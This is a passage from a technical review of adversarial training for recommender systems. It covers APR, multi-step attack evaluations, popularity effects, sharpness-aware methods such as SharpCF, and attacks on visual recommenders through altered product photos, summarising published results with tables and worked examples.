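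In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) perturbed word embeddings with the same kind of gradient step that He and colleagues later used. A variant that needs no labels cut the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%, and every version beat random noise. They proposed the method only as a way to make the classifier more stable, not as a defence, noting that a perturbed vector corresponds to no actual word and that an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

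### Perturbing inputs and perturbing parameters

In image classifiers, inputs and parameters are separate. A layer with weights W turns an input x into Wx. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the result is Wx + Wδ. If the attacker adds δ to the weights instead, the result is Wx + δx. Training against either change is a min-max problem, but the two kinds of training produce different networks.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, compared them. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) perturbs the weights with a single gradient step in order to find flat minima, regions where the loss stays low if the parameters shift a little. The table gives accuracy in percent, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 32/255:

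| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 | 3.4 |
| Perturbed weights (SAM) | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Perturbed inputs, L∞ | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| Perturbed inputs, L2 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

Perturbing the weights improved clean accuracy and gave some protection against altered pictures, but less than half as much as perturbing the pictures did. SAM therefore suits someone who wants better predictions, while adversarial training on the inputs suits someone who expects an attack.

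Matrix factorisation blurs the distinction between parameters and inputs, because an embedding is both a parameter and the first thing the model retrieves when it receives a user number. Unlike the pixels of a single image, a user embedding is shared by every comparison that involves that user, so a perturbation chosen for one triple affects all of that user's other triples. Pixel values also have fixed limits, whereas an embedding can grow to any length during training, so the size of a given ε relative to the embedding can change.

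### The APR objective

APR adds a second BPR loss, calculated after the attack:

L_APR(Θ) = L_BPR(Θ) + λ L_BPR(Θ + Δ*), where Δ* = argmax over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L_BPR(Θ + Δ).

Here Δ contains a perturbation for every user and item embedding, each with an L2 length of at most ε. The number λ sets the weight of the attacked loss. With λ = 1, both losses count equally, as in the FGSM training of Goodfellow and colleagues.

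To find Δ*, He and colleagues take one gradient step. If Γ is the gradient of the loss with respect to one embedding's perturbation, they set

Δ = ε Γ/‖Γ‖.

APR computes its perturbation with the fast gradient method of Goodfellow and colleagues under an L2 budget, so it scales the gradient to length ε instead of taking its sign. Unlike PGD, it has no repeated steps, projection or random start. He and colleagues do not cite the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. APR shares the min-max form with that work, but the evidence that PGD finds near-worst perturbations of images does not carry over to APR. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (2020) lists FGSM among the dominant attacks in recommender research and notes that recommender researchers perturb the model's parameters, whereas vision researchers perturb raw data.

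Training runs as follows:

1. Train the embeddings with ordinary BPR until they have mostly converged.
2. Draw a batch of triples at random.
3. For every user and item in the batch, calculate the gradient of the BPR loss and scale it to length ε.
4. Add these perturbations to the embeddings and calculate the attacked loss.
5. Move the embeddings a small step to reduce the ordinary and the attacked loss together, treating the perturbations as fixed.
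6. Discard the perturbations and return to step 2, stopping when the ranking of held-out items no longer improves.

The formula allows one perturbation per embedding for the whole dataset, but the program chooses a new one for each batch. The same user's embedding can therefore be shifted in different directions in different batches. A perturbation fitted to a single batch can do at least as much damage on that batch as one chosen for the whole dataset, so the attack used in training is potentially stronger than the one in the formula.

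He and colleagues start with BPR because they see no use for perturbations until the model begins to overfit. While it still fits the data poorly, ordinary training is enough to improve it. Starting with BPR also helps because embeddings are usually close to zero at first, and a perturbation of length 0.5 would be much larger than they are. They mention adjusting ε during training as an alternative, but found that pre-training with a constant ε worked well.

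### A worked example

Suppose a user has the embedding (1, 0), the item the user chose has (0.8, 0.2), and another item has (0.5, 0.5). The scores are 0.8 and 0.5, so the model ranks the chosen item higher, with a gap of 0.3.

The attacker wants to close the gap. For the user's vector, the gap grows fastest in the direction of the difference between the items, (0.3, −0.3), so the attacker moves the user the opposite way. For the items, the direction that matters is the user's own vector, (1, 0). The attacker therefore lowers the first number of the chosen item and raises that of the other. Each vector moves by exactly ε:

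| | User | Chosen item | Other item | Score gap | BPR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.30 | 0.554 |
| ε = 0.1 | (0.93, 0.07) | (0.7, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.07 | 0.658 |
| ε = 0.2 | (0.86, 0.14) | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.7, 0.5) | −0.13 | 0.759 |

At ε = 0.1 the model still ranks the chosen item higher, but only just. At ε = 0.2 the order flips.

For this one triple, a single step does nearly as much damage as the best possible perturbation. With ε = 0.1, the step reduces the gap to 0.072, and the best perturbation would reduce it to 0.067. The step falls slightly short because it calculates all three moves from the original vectors, although the best move for each item depends on where the user's vector ends up. This example provides little evidence about an attack on thousands of overlapping triples at once.

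The example also shows how the added loss affects training. BPR alone would push the user's vector in the direction (0.128, −0.128), giving both coordinates equal weight. After the attack with ε = 0.1, the items differ by only 0.1 in the first coordinate but still by 0.3 in the second. The added loss therefore contributes a push of (0.048, −0.145), which makes the user's vector depend more on the second coordinate, where the larger difference remains.

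### Better rankings without an attack

He and colleagues used three public datasets: ratings of businesses on Yelp, images that users saved on Pinterest, and check-ins on Gowalla. They trained a model with BPR for 1,000 passes, then continued from the same point with either APR or more BPR, since longer training alone might improve any model. In most cases, more BPR changed little, while APR clearly improved the results. On Yelp, APR raised the best HR@100 from 0.172 to 0.188.

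The final comparison used embeddings of 64 numbers, with ε = 0.5 and λ = 1:

| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions | HR@100, BPR | HR@100, APR | NDCG@100, BPR | NDCG@100, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 25,677 | 25,815 | 730,790 | 0.172 | 0.189 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| Pinterest | 55,187 | 9,916 | 1,500,809 | 0.340 | 0.360 | 0.089 | 0.094 |
| Gowalla | 54,156 | 52,400 | 1,249,703 | 0.507 | 0.576 | 0.188 | 0.221 |

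APR improved on BPR by 11.2% on average across both metrics, with lists of 50 and 100 items. The gain varied by dataset, from about 6% on Pinterest to 11% on Yelp and 16% on Gowalla. APR also beat NeuMF, a neural recommender with many more parameters, by 2.9% on average. It beat IRGAN, which trains a generator and a discriminator against each other, by 5.9%, though IRGAN was slightly ahead on Yelp in NDCG with lists of 50.

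APR's gain over BPR depends on how good the BPR model was. *Revisiting BPR* (Milogradskii, Lashinin et al., 2024) found that some open-source versions of BPR performed up to 50% worse because they departed from the original. With careful tuning, BPR came close to the best recent methods and beat some of them. He et al. tuned the learning rate and the parameter penalty, but their scoring formula omits item bias, a separate number for each item, which the BPR inventors' own software includes. Their control shows that APR improved this particular model, but not how much it would improve a stronger one.

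The gain plausibly comes from reduced overfitting. The average Gowalla user has 23 recorded check-ins, but BPR fits 64 numbers for each user, and the whole model has more than five parameters per check-in. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on images when training data were scarce, as recommender data nearly always are.

The experiments with embedding size fit this explanation. He and colleagues varied the size from 4 to 64 and found that APR helped at every size, but less in small models, which have less room to overfit. On all three datasets, APR with embeddings of size 32 had a higher hit ratio than BPR with size 64. In image classification, by contrast, the smallest networks in the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues could not learn at all under attack.

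Rankings were best with a perturbation budget ε of around 0.5. Below 0.1, APR behaved much like BPR, and above 1 the rankings deteriorated sharply because the perturbations overwhelmed what the model had learned. The adversarial loss weight λ mattered less. Performance improved gradually as λ rose to 1, then stayed about the same up to 1,000, where APR trains almost entirely on perturbed embeddings, much as PGD training uses only attacked images.

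### Smaller losses under attack

He and colleagues then repeated their attack on the finished models. The table shows how far NDCG fell, relative to each model's own score without an attack:

| Attack budget and training | Yelp | Pinterest | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5, BPR | 22.1% | 9.5% | 26.3% |
| ε = 0.5, APR | 4.7% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| ε = 1, BPR | 42.7% | 25.1% | 53.0% |
| ε = 1, APR | 12.5% | 7.2% | 13.2% |
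| ε = 2, BPR | 63.8% | 55.7% | 78.0% |
| ε = 2, APR | 31.0% | 23.4% | 29.2% |

At ε = 0.5, the APR models under attack still ranked better on all three datasets than the BPR models did without an attack. On Gowalla, for example, the attack lowered the APR model's NDCG by 2.9%, to about 0.215, compared with 0.188 for the BPR model without an attack. The advantage also held at ε = 2, four times the value used in training. However, the attack was the same single step that APR uses in training, and networks trained on FGSM had shown that such a test can be misleading.

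### The growth of the embeddings

A model can also appear more robust to perturbations of a fixed size, without having learned anything, by making its embeddings longer. Suppose every vector in the worked example doubles in length. All scores become four times as large, so the order of the items and every ranking metric stay the same. But the perturbation needed to flip the order doubles. An attack with ε = 0.2, which flipped the order before, now reduces the gap from 1.2 to about 0.29 and leaves the chosen item ahead.

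Earlier researchers knew of this loophole. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when they perturbed the inner layers of a network, units with no upper limit on their output produced larger values, so they usually preferred to perturb the input. Miyato and colleagues warned that a text model could make perturbations insignificant by learning very long word vectors, so they rescaled the vectors to a fixed average and spread.

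He and colleagues did not rescale their embeddings. On Yelp and Gowalla, they found that APR increased the size of the embeddings, whereas an ordinary penalty on large parameters reduced it. They acknowledged that a perturbation of fixed length has less effect on longer embeddings, but argued that merely scaling up the parameters cannot improve generalisation, so the better rankings show that APR also changed the embeddings in a meaningful way.

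That reply is sound for the rankings, since multiplying all the embeddings by the same number would have left HR and NDCG unchanged, and both rose. It does not settle how much of the resistance to attack came from length alone. On Gowalla, the APR model lost 29.2% at ε = 2, only a little more than the BPR model lost at ε = 0.5, so embeddings between three and four times as long would roughly account for the difference. On Pinterest, a little over twice as long would be enough. He and colleagues did not repeat the attack with ε scaled to the length of each model's embeddings, which would have separated the effect of length from other sources of resistance.

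The problem also arises outside recommenders. *ASAM* (2021) shows that the right perturbation size for SAM depends on the scale of the weights, and proposes a version that adapts to that scale. Within a single recommender, a fixed ε also affects items unequally. *Test Time Embedding Normalization for Popularity Bias Mitigation* (2023) found correlations of 0.62 to 0.71 between an item's popularity and the length of its BPR embedding, so the same perturbation is relatively smaller for a popular item than for an obscure one.

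### Stability and security

The attacker in APR can see every embedding in the system and move all of them at once, which on Gowalla means moving more than 100,000 vectors. No customer or seller can do this. Someone with write access to the operator's parameters would have no reason to stay within ε, since they could put any item at the top of any list.

He and colleagues wanted a more stable model that generalises better, and described research on fake user profiles as "orthogonal" to theirs. Later papers separate the two less clearly. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, place adversarial training among the defences against malicious attacks. *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality* (2021) describes APR's aim as distinguishing positive items from negative ones "also in adversarial settings",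 but does not name an attacker who could create those settings.

The survey by Zhang, Cao and colleagues also explains why real attacks on this kind of model differ so much from attacks on image classifiers. Matrix factorisation has no embedding for a new user or item until the operator updates the model, and in use it receives only user and item IDs, so an evasion attacker has no input to perturb slightly. An attacker has to change the training data instead, for instance by adding fake users. Retraining on that data moves the embeddings, but the movement isn't bounded by ε. The attacker also targets particular items, whereas the adversary in APR tries to worsen the whole ranking.

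Resistance to small shifts in the embeddings is still useful to an operator, because embeddings move whenever the model is retrained on new purchases and change slightly when they are stored with fewer digits. These shifts are not worst-case, though, and the BPR model on Gowalla already withstood random shifts of length 0.4 with a loss of only 1.6%.

The threat becomes more realistic when the model computes embeddings from material that sellers supply. *Band Together* (2026) also perturbs embeddings during training, but uses those of product images and descriptions, to defend against sellers who alter this content to promote an item. For embeddings learned from ID numbers alone, the evidence from 2018 supports APR as a way to improve rankings. Its resistance to perturbations had been tested only against a one-step attack until 2020, when *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender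 Systems Embeddings* tested it against PGD.

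## How Adversarial Personalized Ranking fared in later tests

APR trains against a single gradient step. Image classifiers trained that way had scored 0.0% under PGD, which gave reason to doubt that APR would resist stronger attacks. When researchers attacked APR models with many steps, they lost about half of their ranking quality or slightly more, but did not collapse. Other studies examined which items APR favours and why it improves ordinary recommendations.

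### Attacks with many steps

Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues ran the test in 2020 and published it the next year as *MSAP*. They used film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from LastFM, each with about a million interactions. One model trained with BPR for 2,000 passes through the data, and the other switched to APR halfway.

The one-step attack was the one APR uses in training, with ε = 0.5. The many-step attacks took steps of length ε/4. After each step, any number in an embedding that had moved by more than ε went back to that limit. PGD began at a random point and a second version at the original embeddings, but they did almost equal damage. The table gives NDCG for lists of ten items, with the PGD figures averaged over attacks of different lengths:

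| Dataset and training | No attack | One step | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM, BPR | 0.203 | 0.122 | 0.010 |
| LastFM, APR | 0.242 | 0.215 | 0.103 |
| MovieLens, BPR | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.017 |
| MovieLens, APR | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.023 |

PGD reduced the BPR models' NDCG by 95% on LastFM and 62% on MovieLens, and the APR models' NDCG by 57% and 50%. After about 25 steps, the BPR model on LastFM ranked artists no better than chance. The APR model's NDCG fell to 0.115 after 30 steps and 0.111 after 50, so it seemed to be levelling off.

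The image networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM were more accurate under FGSM than without an attack, because of label leaking. APR models rank items less accurately under the one-step attack than without it, so they show no sign of label leaking. A plausible reason is that matrix factorisation only multiplies two vectors together and has no hidden layers that could curve the loss surface in a way that defeats a single-step attack.

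The attacks used the same ε, but the many-step attacks could move an embedding further. A single step moves it a straight-line distance of 0.5. The many-step attacks could change each of its 64 numbers by up to 0.5, which allows a total distance of 4, and 25 steps of 0.125 can cover up to 3.1. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, the 2020 version of the study, reports that 25 steps with ε = 0.1 did as much damage as one step with ε = 0.5, and concludes that the many-step attack needs only a fifth of the budget. But those 25 steps can cover a distance of 0.625, so they may have done as much damage because they moved the embedding further rather than because they searched better. The extra distance makes APR's partial resistance to the many-step attacks more impressive. However, ε did not grow with the magnitude of the embeddings, so APR may again have gained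 some of its resistance by increasing that magnitude.

The 2020 version also tested subsets of the MovieLens data. PGD reduced the BPR model's NDCG by 43.8% where users had rated 5.1% of all possible user–film pairs, and by 28.9% where they had rated 13.9%. This fits the view that much of BPR's sensitivity comes from overfitting scarce data. Rating density made little difference to the APR models.

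### Popular items

Four of the same five researchers then studied how APR affects the variety of recommendations, in *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality*. They suspected APR would favour popular items because of how BPR draws its training examples.

Each BPR update raises the score of an item the user chose and lowers the score of one the user did not choose. The program draws chosen items from the record, where popular items appear often, but draws unchosen items evenly from the catalogue. In the study's Amazon data, the most popular fifth of the 2,549 items had 57% of the 77,328 ratings. In one pass through the data, the score of an average item in that fifth is therefore raised about 87 times and lowered about 30 times, while the score of an average item outside it is raised about 16 times and lowered about 30 times.

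BPR scales each update by a factor of 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen item's score minus the other's. The factor is 0.5 when the gap is 0, but only 0.007 when the gap is 5. After a few passes, it was below 0.01 for more than 85% of the Amazon triples, so BPR had almost stopped learning and the imbalance had little further effect.

APR adds a second update, whose factor depends on the gap after the attack. If the attack cuts the gap from 5 to 1, the factor rises from 0.007 to 0.27. Even after 100 passes of APR, fewer than 10% of the Amazon triples had a factor below 0.1 after the attack. Learning therefore resumed, and so did the imbalance. When the researchers added up the updates for each group of items, the net push towards popular items was large early in BPR training, shrank almost to zero, and grew again as soon as APR began.

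They then compared lists of 50 recommendations:

| Measure | MovieLens 100K, BPR | MovieLens 100K, APR | Amazon, BPR | Amazon, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit ratio | 0.387 | 0.397 | 0.208 | 0.213 |
| NDCG | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.066 | 0.069 |
| Novelty (higher for less popular items) | 2.77 | 2.76 | 6.04 | 5.68 |
| Share of the catalogue recommended to anyone | 71.2% | 71.2% | 99.4% | 90.6% |
| Mean number of ratings per recommended item | 177 | 177 | 107 | 131 |
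| Items per list from the less popular 80% | 14.4 | 14.2 | 17.7 | 14.1 |

On Amazon, APR improved accuracy by 3% to 5% but removed about a fifth of the less popular items from the average list. This reduction was tiny on MovieLens. The Amazon data are much sparser, and the researchers suggest that sparsity makes the reduction larger, but two datasets are too few to establish that.

APR can recommend fewer obscure items and still be right more often when it does recommend one. In *MSAP*, it raised NDCG on the least popular quarter of MovieLens films from 0.054 to 0.172, a much larger gain than on the most popular quarter. But the number of different films it recommended fell from 2,247 to 1,486, and on LastFM the number of artists fell from 6,220 to 3,847.

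### Why a flat region might help

Suppose the training loss is the height of a landscape in which each location is one setting of the parameters. APR's attacked loss is the highest point the attacker can reach within distance ρ of the current location. It splits into two parts:

max L(Θ + Δ) = L(Θ) + [ max L(Θ + Δ) − L(Θ) ].

The bracketed term is the sharpness, or how much the loss can rise nearby. The total is small only if the loss is low and rises little nearby. Researchers call this a flat minimum.

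In a model with one parameter, w, the training loss might have two valleys, a narrow one near w = 0, where the loss is 10w², and a wide one near w = 5, where it is 0.1 + (w − 5)². Under ordinary training, the bottom of the narrow valley is better because the loss there is 0 instead of 0.1. If an attacker can move w by 0.5, the worst-case loss is 2.5 in the narrow valley and 0.35 in the wide one, so the wide one is better under adversarial training. The loss is slightly different on new data, which for a recommender are the choices users have yet to make. If both valleys shift sideways by 0.3, the loss at the old minimum becomes 0.9 in the narrow valley but only 0.19 in the wide one.

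A second argument is based on simplicity. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) explains that parameters at a flat minimum need fewer digits to keep the loss low, so the model has a shorter description, and simpler models often generalise better.

Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2023) connected these ideas to APR in *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free*. They trained on the attacked loss alone and found no significant difference from training on the full APR loss on four datasets. The attacked loss has the same form as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which perturbs a network's weights. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Embedding Learning in Federated Recommendation* (2026) gives the same one-step solution for SAM that APR uses. However, SAM sets one limit on the perturbation of all the parameters together, while APR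 allows each embedding its own perturbation of length ε.

Chen and colleagues also adapted a guarantee from work on SAM. Under certain conditions, the expected loss on new data is at most the worst-case training loss plus a term that grows with ‖Θ‖²/ρ². The guarantee holds only for the true worst-case loss, which a single step does not find. APR also makes the embeddings grow, which weakens the guarantee.

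### SharpCF

APR needs one gradient for the attack and another for the update, which nearly doubles the training time. Chen and colleagues designed SharpCF to flatten the loss without the extra gradient. If the loss is roughly linear within the budget, the sharpness is about ρ times the length of the gradient. A long gradient also makes the loss fall quickly during training, so they penalise rapid change instead:

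L_SharpCF = L_BPR + (λ/B) Σ (ŷ_now − ŷ_before)².

The sum runs over the B chosen items in a batch, and ŷ_before is the score the model gave the same user and item three passes earlier. A score that rises from 2.0 to 2.6 adds 0.36 to the sum. The formula leaves out unchosen items because the program draws new ones each time. Training starts with 200 passes of ordinary BPR so that the scores settle before the penalty begins.

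The derivation is loose. The algebra leads to a difference between two losses, which Chen and colleagues replaced with its square to avoid cancelling part of the BPR loss. They then replaced the losses with scores. The case for SharpCF therefore depends on its results:

| Dataset | NDCG@20: BPR | APR | SharpCF | Seconds per pass: BPR | APR | SharpCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.395 | 16.5 | 30.5 | 17.1 |
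| Gowalla | 0.140 | 0.152 | 0.159 | 28.3 | 50.1 | 28.7 |
| Yelp2018 | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.061 | 45.8 | 88.6 | 46.1 |
| Amazon-Book | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 127.8 | 230.1 | 128.9 |

In Chen and colleagues' tests, SharpCF beat BPR by an average of 18.1% and APR by an average of 6.8% across all measures. It has to keep old scores in memory. On Amazon-Book, three passes of scores come to as many as 9 million numbers, about half as many as the model's parameters, though they call the memory needed negligible.

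SharpCF's advantage over APR did not hold up when another group tested both. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) measured NDCG and recall, the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the list. On Gowalla without an attack, SharpCF had slightly better recall than APR (13.2% against 13.1%) but lower NDCG (0.100 against 0.107). On Yelp2018, APR was ahead on both measures. SharpCF's speed is therefore better established than its accuracy. Both methods clearly beat plain matrix factorisation on these two datasets, which supports the original claim that adversarial training improves rankings. On a third dataset, of news articles, APR brought almost no gain.

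Zhang and colleagues also allowed larger perturbations for users with longer embeddings, instead of using one ε for everyone. This raised NDCG on Gowalla slightly, from APR's 0.107 to 0.109.

### Doubts about flatness

To check whether APR finds flatter minima, Chen and colleagues moved the parameters of trained models along a random direction and plotted the loss. The loss rose more steeply for BPR than for APR or SharpCF on all four datasets. This is weak evidence of flatter minima, because in the original APR experiments random shifts hardly harmed BPR models, while adversarial shifts of the same size harmed them badly.

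Flatness also depends on how a model is parameterised. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) describes a result by Dinh and colleagues that the same function can have a minimum of almost any flatness under different parameterisations. In the earlier matrix factorisation example, an attack with ε = 0.1 cut the score gap from 0.30 to 0.07. Multiplying the user's embedding by 10 and dividing the items' by 10 leaves every score unchanged, but the same attack then cuts the gap to −1.69. The two models make identical recommendations, so their difference in sharpness cannot affect how well they generalise.

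*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) examines the logistic loss, which BPR also uses. It shows, for a small network, that a solution can fit its training data perfectly and be arbitrarily flat, so flatness alone does not guarantee generalization, though flatness combined with low-confidence predictions can. BPR had a similar problem on the Amazon data. Most of its gradients were close to zero, so by the approximation behind SharpCF it was already in a flat region, yet an attack of ordinary size made the gradients large again. Gradient length is therefore a poor measure of sharpness for such a model.

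More general results on flat minima are also mixed. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs a smooth, bowl-shaped loss for which a flat minimum can generalise badly and a sharp minimum can generalise as well as possible. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) suggests that flat minima may generalise poorly when data are scarce, as they usually are for recommenders.

In practice, training for flatness often helps. *Sharpness-Aware Cross-Domain Recommendation to Cold-Start Users* (2024) cites a large experimental study in which measures of sharpness predicted generalisation better than any other measures, and applies SAM to users with no history. *Taming the Long Tail* (2026) adjusts the sharpness penalty for each item in recommenders built on large language models. It reports that unpopular items had flatter minima and were recommended much better. APR favoured popular items on Amazon,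 but this result suggests that a sharpness penalty need not do so.

These gains may have a cause other than flatness. Zhang and colleagues analysed a simplified system with one item and a simpler loss than BPR's. They proved that, after the same ordinary training, one pass of adversarial training leaves a lower error than one more ordinary pass. But APR adds a second loss, so with λ = 1 its steps in that system are about twice as long, and some of the benefit may come from faster learning. The factors measured on Amazon suggest a related explanation, that APR helps because it restarts training after BPR has stalled. The 2018 control, which gave BPR more passes, cannot rule this out because a stalled model gains little from them. A fairer control would keep BPR learning by training it on unchosen items that the model still ranks too high.

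## Recommenders that use product images

The attacker in APR changes embeddings, which no outsider can access. But many shops also rank products using photos that sellers supply. A seller can slightly alter a photo of a sandal, as in an attack on an image classifier, so that the recommender shows the sandal to more customers. Researchers have tried adversarial training on both the recommender and the image network that feeds it.

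### From photo to score

Recommenders that use product images usually start with a network already trained to classify photographs, such as ResNet-50. The operator drops the final step, which picks a class, and keeps the numbers the network computes just before it. With ResNet-50, each photo becomes a vector of 2,048 features, written c_i for item i.

Visual Bayesian Personalized Ranking (VBPR), the standard recommender of this kind, adds a visual term to matrix factorisation:

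ŷ(u, i) = p_u · q_i + h_u · (E c_i).

The first term is the product of the user and item embeddings. In the second term, the matrix E compresses the features into a short vector, typically of 64 numbers, and h_u describes the user's visual preferences. Training with the BPR loss adjusts all the parameters except those of the image network.

The photo matters most for new products. An item that nobody has bought yet has no useful q_i, so its score depends on the visual term alone.

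### Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation

Tang, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System*, adapted APR to this design and called the result Adversarial Multimedia Recommendation (AMR). They simplified the score to p_u · (q_i + E c_i) and trained on

min over Θ of [ L_BPR(Θ) + λ · max over Δ of L_BPR(Θ, Δ) ], with ‖Δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every item.

The second loss uses c_i + Δ_i in place of the features c_i. As in APR, training starts from a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way, and the perturbation Δ_i is one gradient step scaled to length ε.

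AMR perturbs the features instead of the pixels. Tang and colleagues expected that training the image network together with the recommender would overfit the sparse purchase data, and that computing gradients through the whole network would be too slow.

A single step is easier to justify here than in APR because the score is linear in the features. For one comparison between two items, the step therefore gives the worst allowed perturbation exactly. That perturbation lowers the score gap by 2ε times the length of the vector Eᵀp_u, which measures how strongly the user's score responds to each feature. If that length is 5 and ε is 0.1, the gap falls by 1. AMR therefore discourages the model from depending too heavily on small differences between photos.

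Tang and colleagues tested AMR on images that users saved on Pinterest and on women's products from Amazon. For each user, the model ranked one hidden item against 999 others:

| Dataset | Users | Items | Interactions | HR@10, VBPR | HR@10, AMR | NDCG@10, VBPR | NDCG@10, AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | 3,226 | 4,998 | 9,844 | 0.183 | 0.203 | 0.116 | 0.123 |
| Amazon | 83,337 | 299,555 | 706,949 | 0.175 | 0.186 | 0.111 | 0.117 |

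Training VBPR for longer did not bring a similar gain. On Pinterest, AMR raised the hit ratio by 74% for items absent from the training data but by only 6.2% for other items, which is consistent with AMR mainly improving how the recommender uses photos.

They then perturbed the features of the finished models. NDCG@10 fell by the following amounts:

| Attack budget | Pinterest, VBPR | Pinterest, AMR | Amazon, VBPR | Amazon, AMR |
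|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 8.7% | 1.4% |
| ε = 0.1 | 11.9% | 6.2% | 30.4% | 5.3% |
| ε = 0.2 | 31.8% | 18.4% | 67.7% | 20.2% |

This is again the one-step attack used in training, and a seller cannot edit features directly. Tang and colleagues gave two possible reasons why a small change to a photo can change the ranking. The image network may turn it into a large change in the features, or the recommender may turn a small change in the features into a large change in the score. AMR can only help with the second.

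### Attacks on the pixels

In *TAaMR*, Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020) attacked the product photos themselves. Their attacker picks a category that the shop rarely recommends, such as sandals, and a more popular one, such as running shoes. He or she then alters the sandal photos so that the image network classifies them as running shoes, hoping that the recommender will suggest the sandals more often.

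*A Study of Defensive Methods to Protect Visual Recommendation against Adversarial Manipulation* (Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a robust image network would stop this. Merra's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (2021), gives detailed results for the same set-up. One defence was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained with ε = 4/255. The other used free adversarial training, which needs less computation because it updates the parameters and the perturbation from the same gradient calculation.

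The attacker had full knowledge of the image network and used FGSM, ten-step PGD or the Carlini–Wagner attack. FGSM and PGD had a budget of 4/255, while Carlini–Wagner has no fixed budget and searches for a small L2 change that produces the target class. Merra retrained the recommender on the altered photos after each attack, so this was an evasion attack on the image network and a poisoning attack on the recommender.

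Adversarial training made the networks much more resistant to attack. On Amazon Men, PGD produced the attacker's target class for 97% of photos with the ordinary network and 18% with the adversarially trained one. The Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate fell from 89% to 48%. On Tradesy, a second-hand fashion site, that attack still succeeded on 80% of photos with the adversarially trained network.

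The effect on recommendations was less clear. The table gives the average number of products from the attacked category in a list of 20:

| Dataset and recommender | Ordinary network, no attack | Ordinary network, PGD | Robust network, no attack | Robust network, PGD | Robust network, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Men, VBPR | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Amazon Men, AMR | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
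| Amazon Women, VBPR | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Amazon Women, AMR | 0.99 | 1.27 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Tradesy, VBPR | 0.42 | 1.31 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Tradesy, AMR | 0.37 | 1.08 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

AMR did not stop PGD when the image network was ordinary: on Amazon Men, the number of sandals more than doubled. The size of the feature changes helps explain why. The mean squared change that Merra reports implies that PGD moved the 2,048 features a distance of about 8.7, whereas Tang and colleagues got their best results by training with ε between 0.1 and 1.

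After a PGD attack, the recommendation lists always contained fewer attacked products with the robust network than with the ordinary one. But the attack still increased the number of these products in four of the six rows, and Merra concludes that robust image networks did not protect VBPR.

That conclusion is uncertain because some of the rise may come from retraining. On Amazon Men with the robust network, PGD moved the features by only about 0.26 and the Carlini–Wagner attack moved them by about 2.4, yet the sandal counts were almost the same. In an earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Study of DNNs Robustification Inefficacy in Protecting Visual Recommenders* (Anelli, Di Noia and colleagues, 2020), AMR with the robust network recommended only 224 different products when trained on the original photos, but 1,496 after retraining on the PGD photos. Slightly altered sandal photos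 can hardly account for so large a change. Retraining on unaltered photos would show how much the lists vary from one run to the next.

In both versions of the study, the researchers also helped the attacker by saving the altered photos in a lossless format, because compression such as JPEG can weaken the attack. The effects might be smaller in a shop that compresses uploads.

### Why the rank can move when the label does not

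A classifier's label changes only when another class scores higher, so the image's features can shift somewhat without changing the label. The recommender uses the features themselves, so even a small shift can change a score.

Suppose a photo has two features, and the network labels it "sandal" whenever the first is larger. An attack moves the features from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.7, 0.4) without changing the label. For a user whose score responds to the features with weights (−1, 2), the visual part of the score rises from −0.5 to 0.1. The sandal overtakes every product scored between its old and new scores, which could be many in a catalogue of thousands.

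Adversarial training teaches the image network to resist perturbations that make classification worse. It does not directly limit how much a perturbation can change the features, and it is not tailored to the directions in feature space that matter to a particular recommender.

An attack can also change most labels without putting more of the target category in the recommendations. On Amazon Men with the ordinary network, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed 89% of the labels as intended, but the number of sandals in VBPR's lists fell slightly, from 0.65 to 0.61. In the 2020 version, Anelli and colleagues doubled PGD's budget to 8/255. Its success rate was already 97%, so it could rise by at most three points, but the mean squared change in the features more than tripled and the number of sandals rose from 1.09 to 1.57. The distance the features move is therefore a better guide to the damage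 than the share of changed labels, at least for an undefended network.

### Effects on recommendation quality

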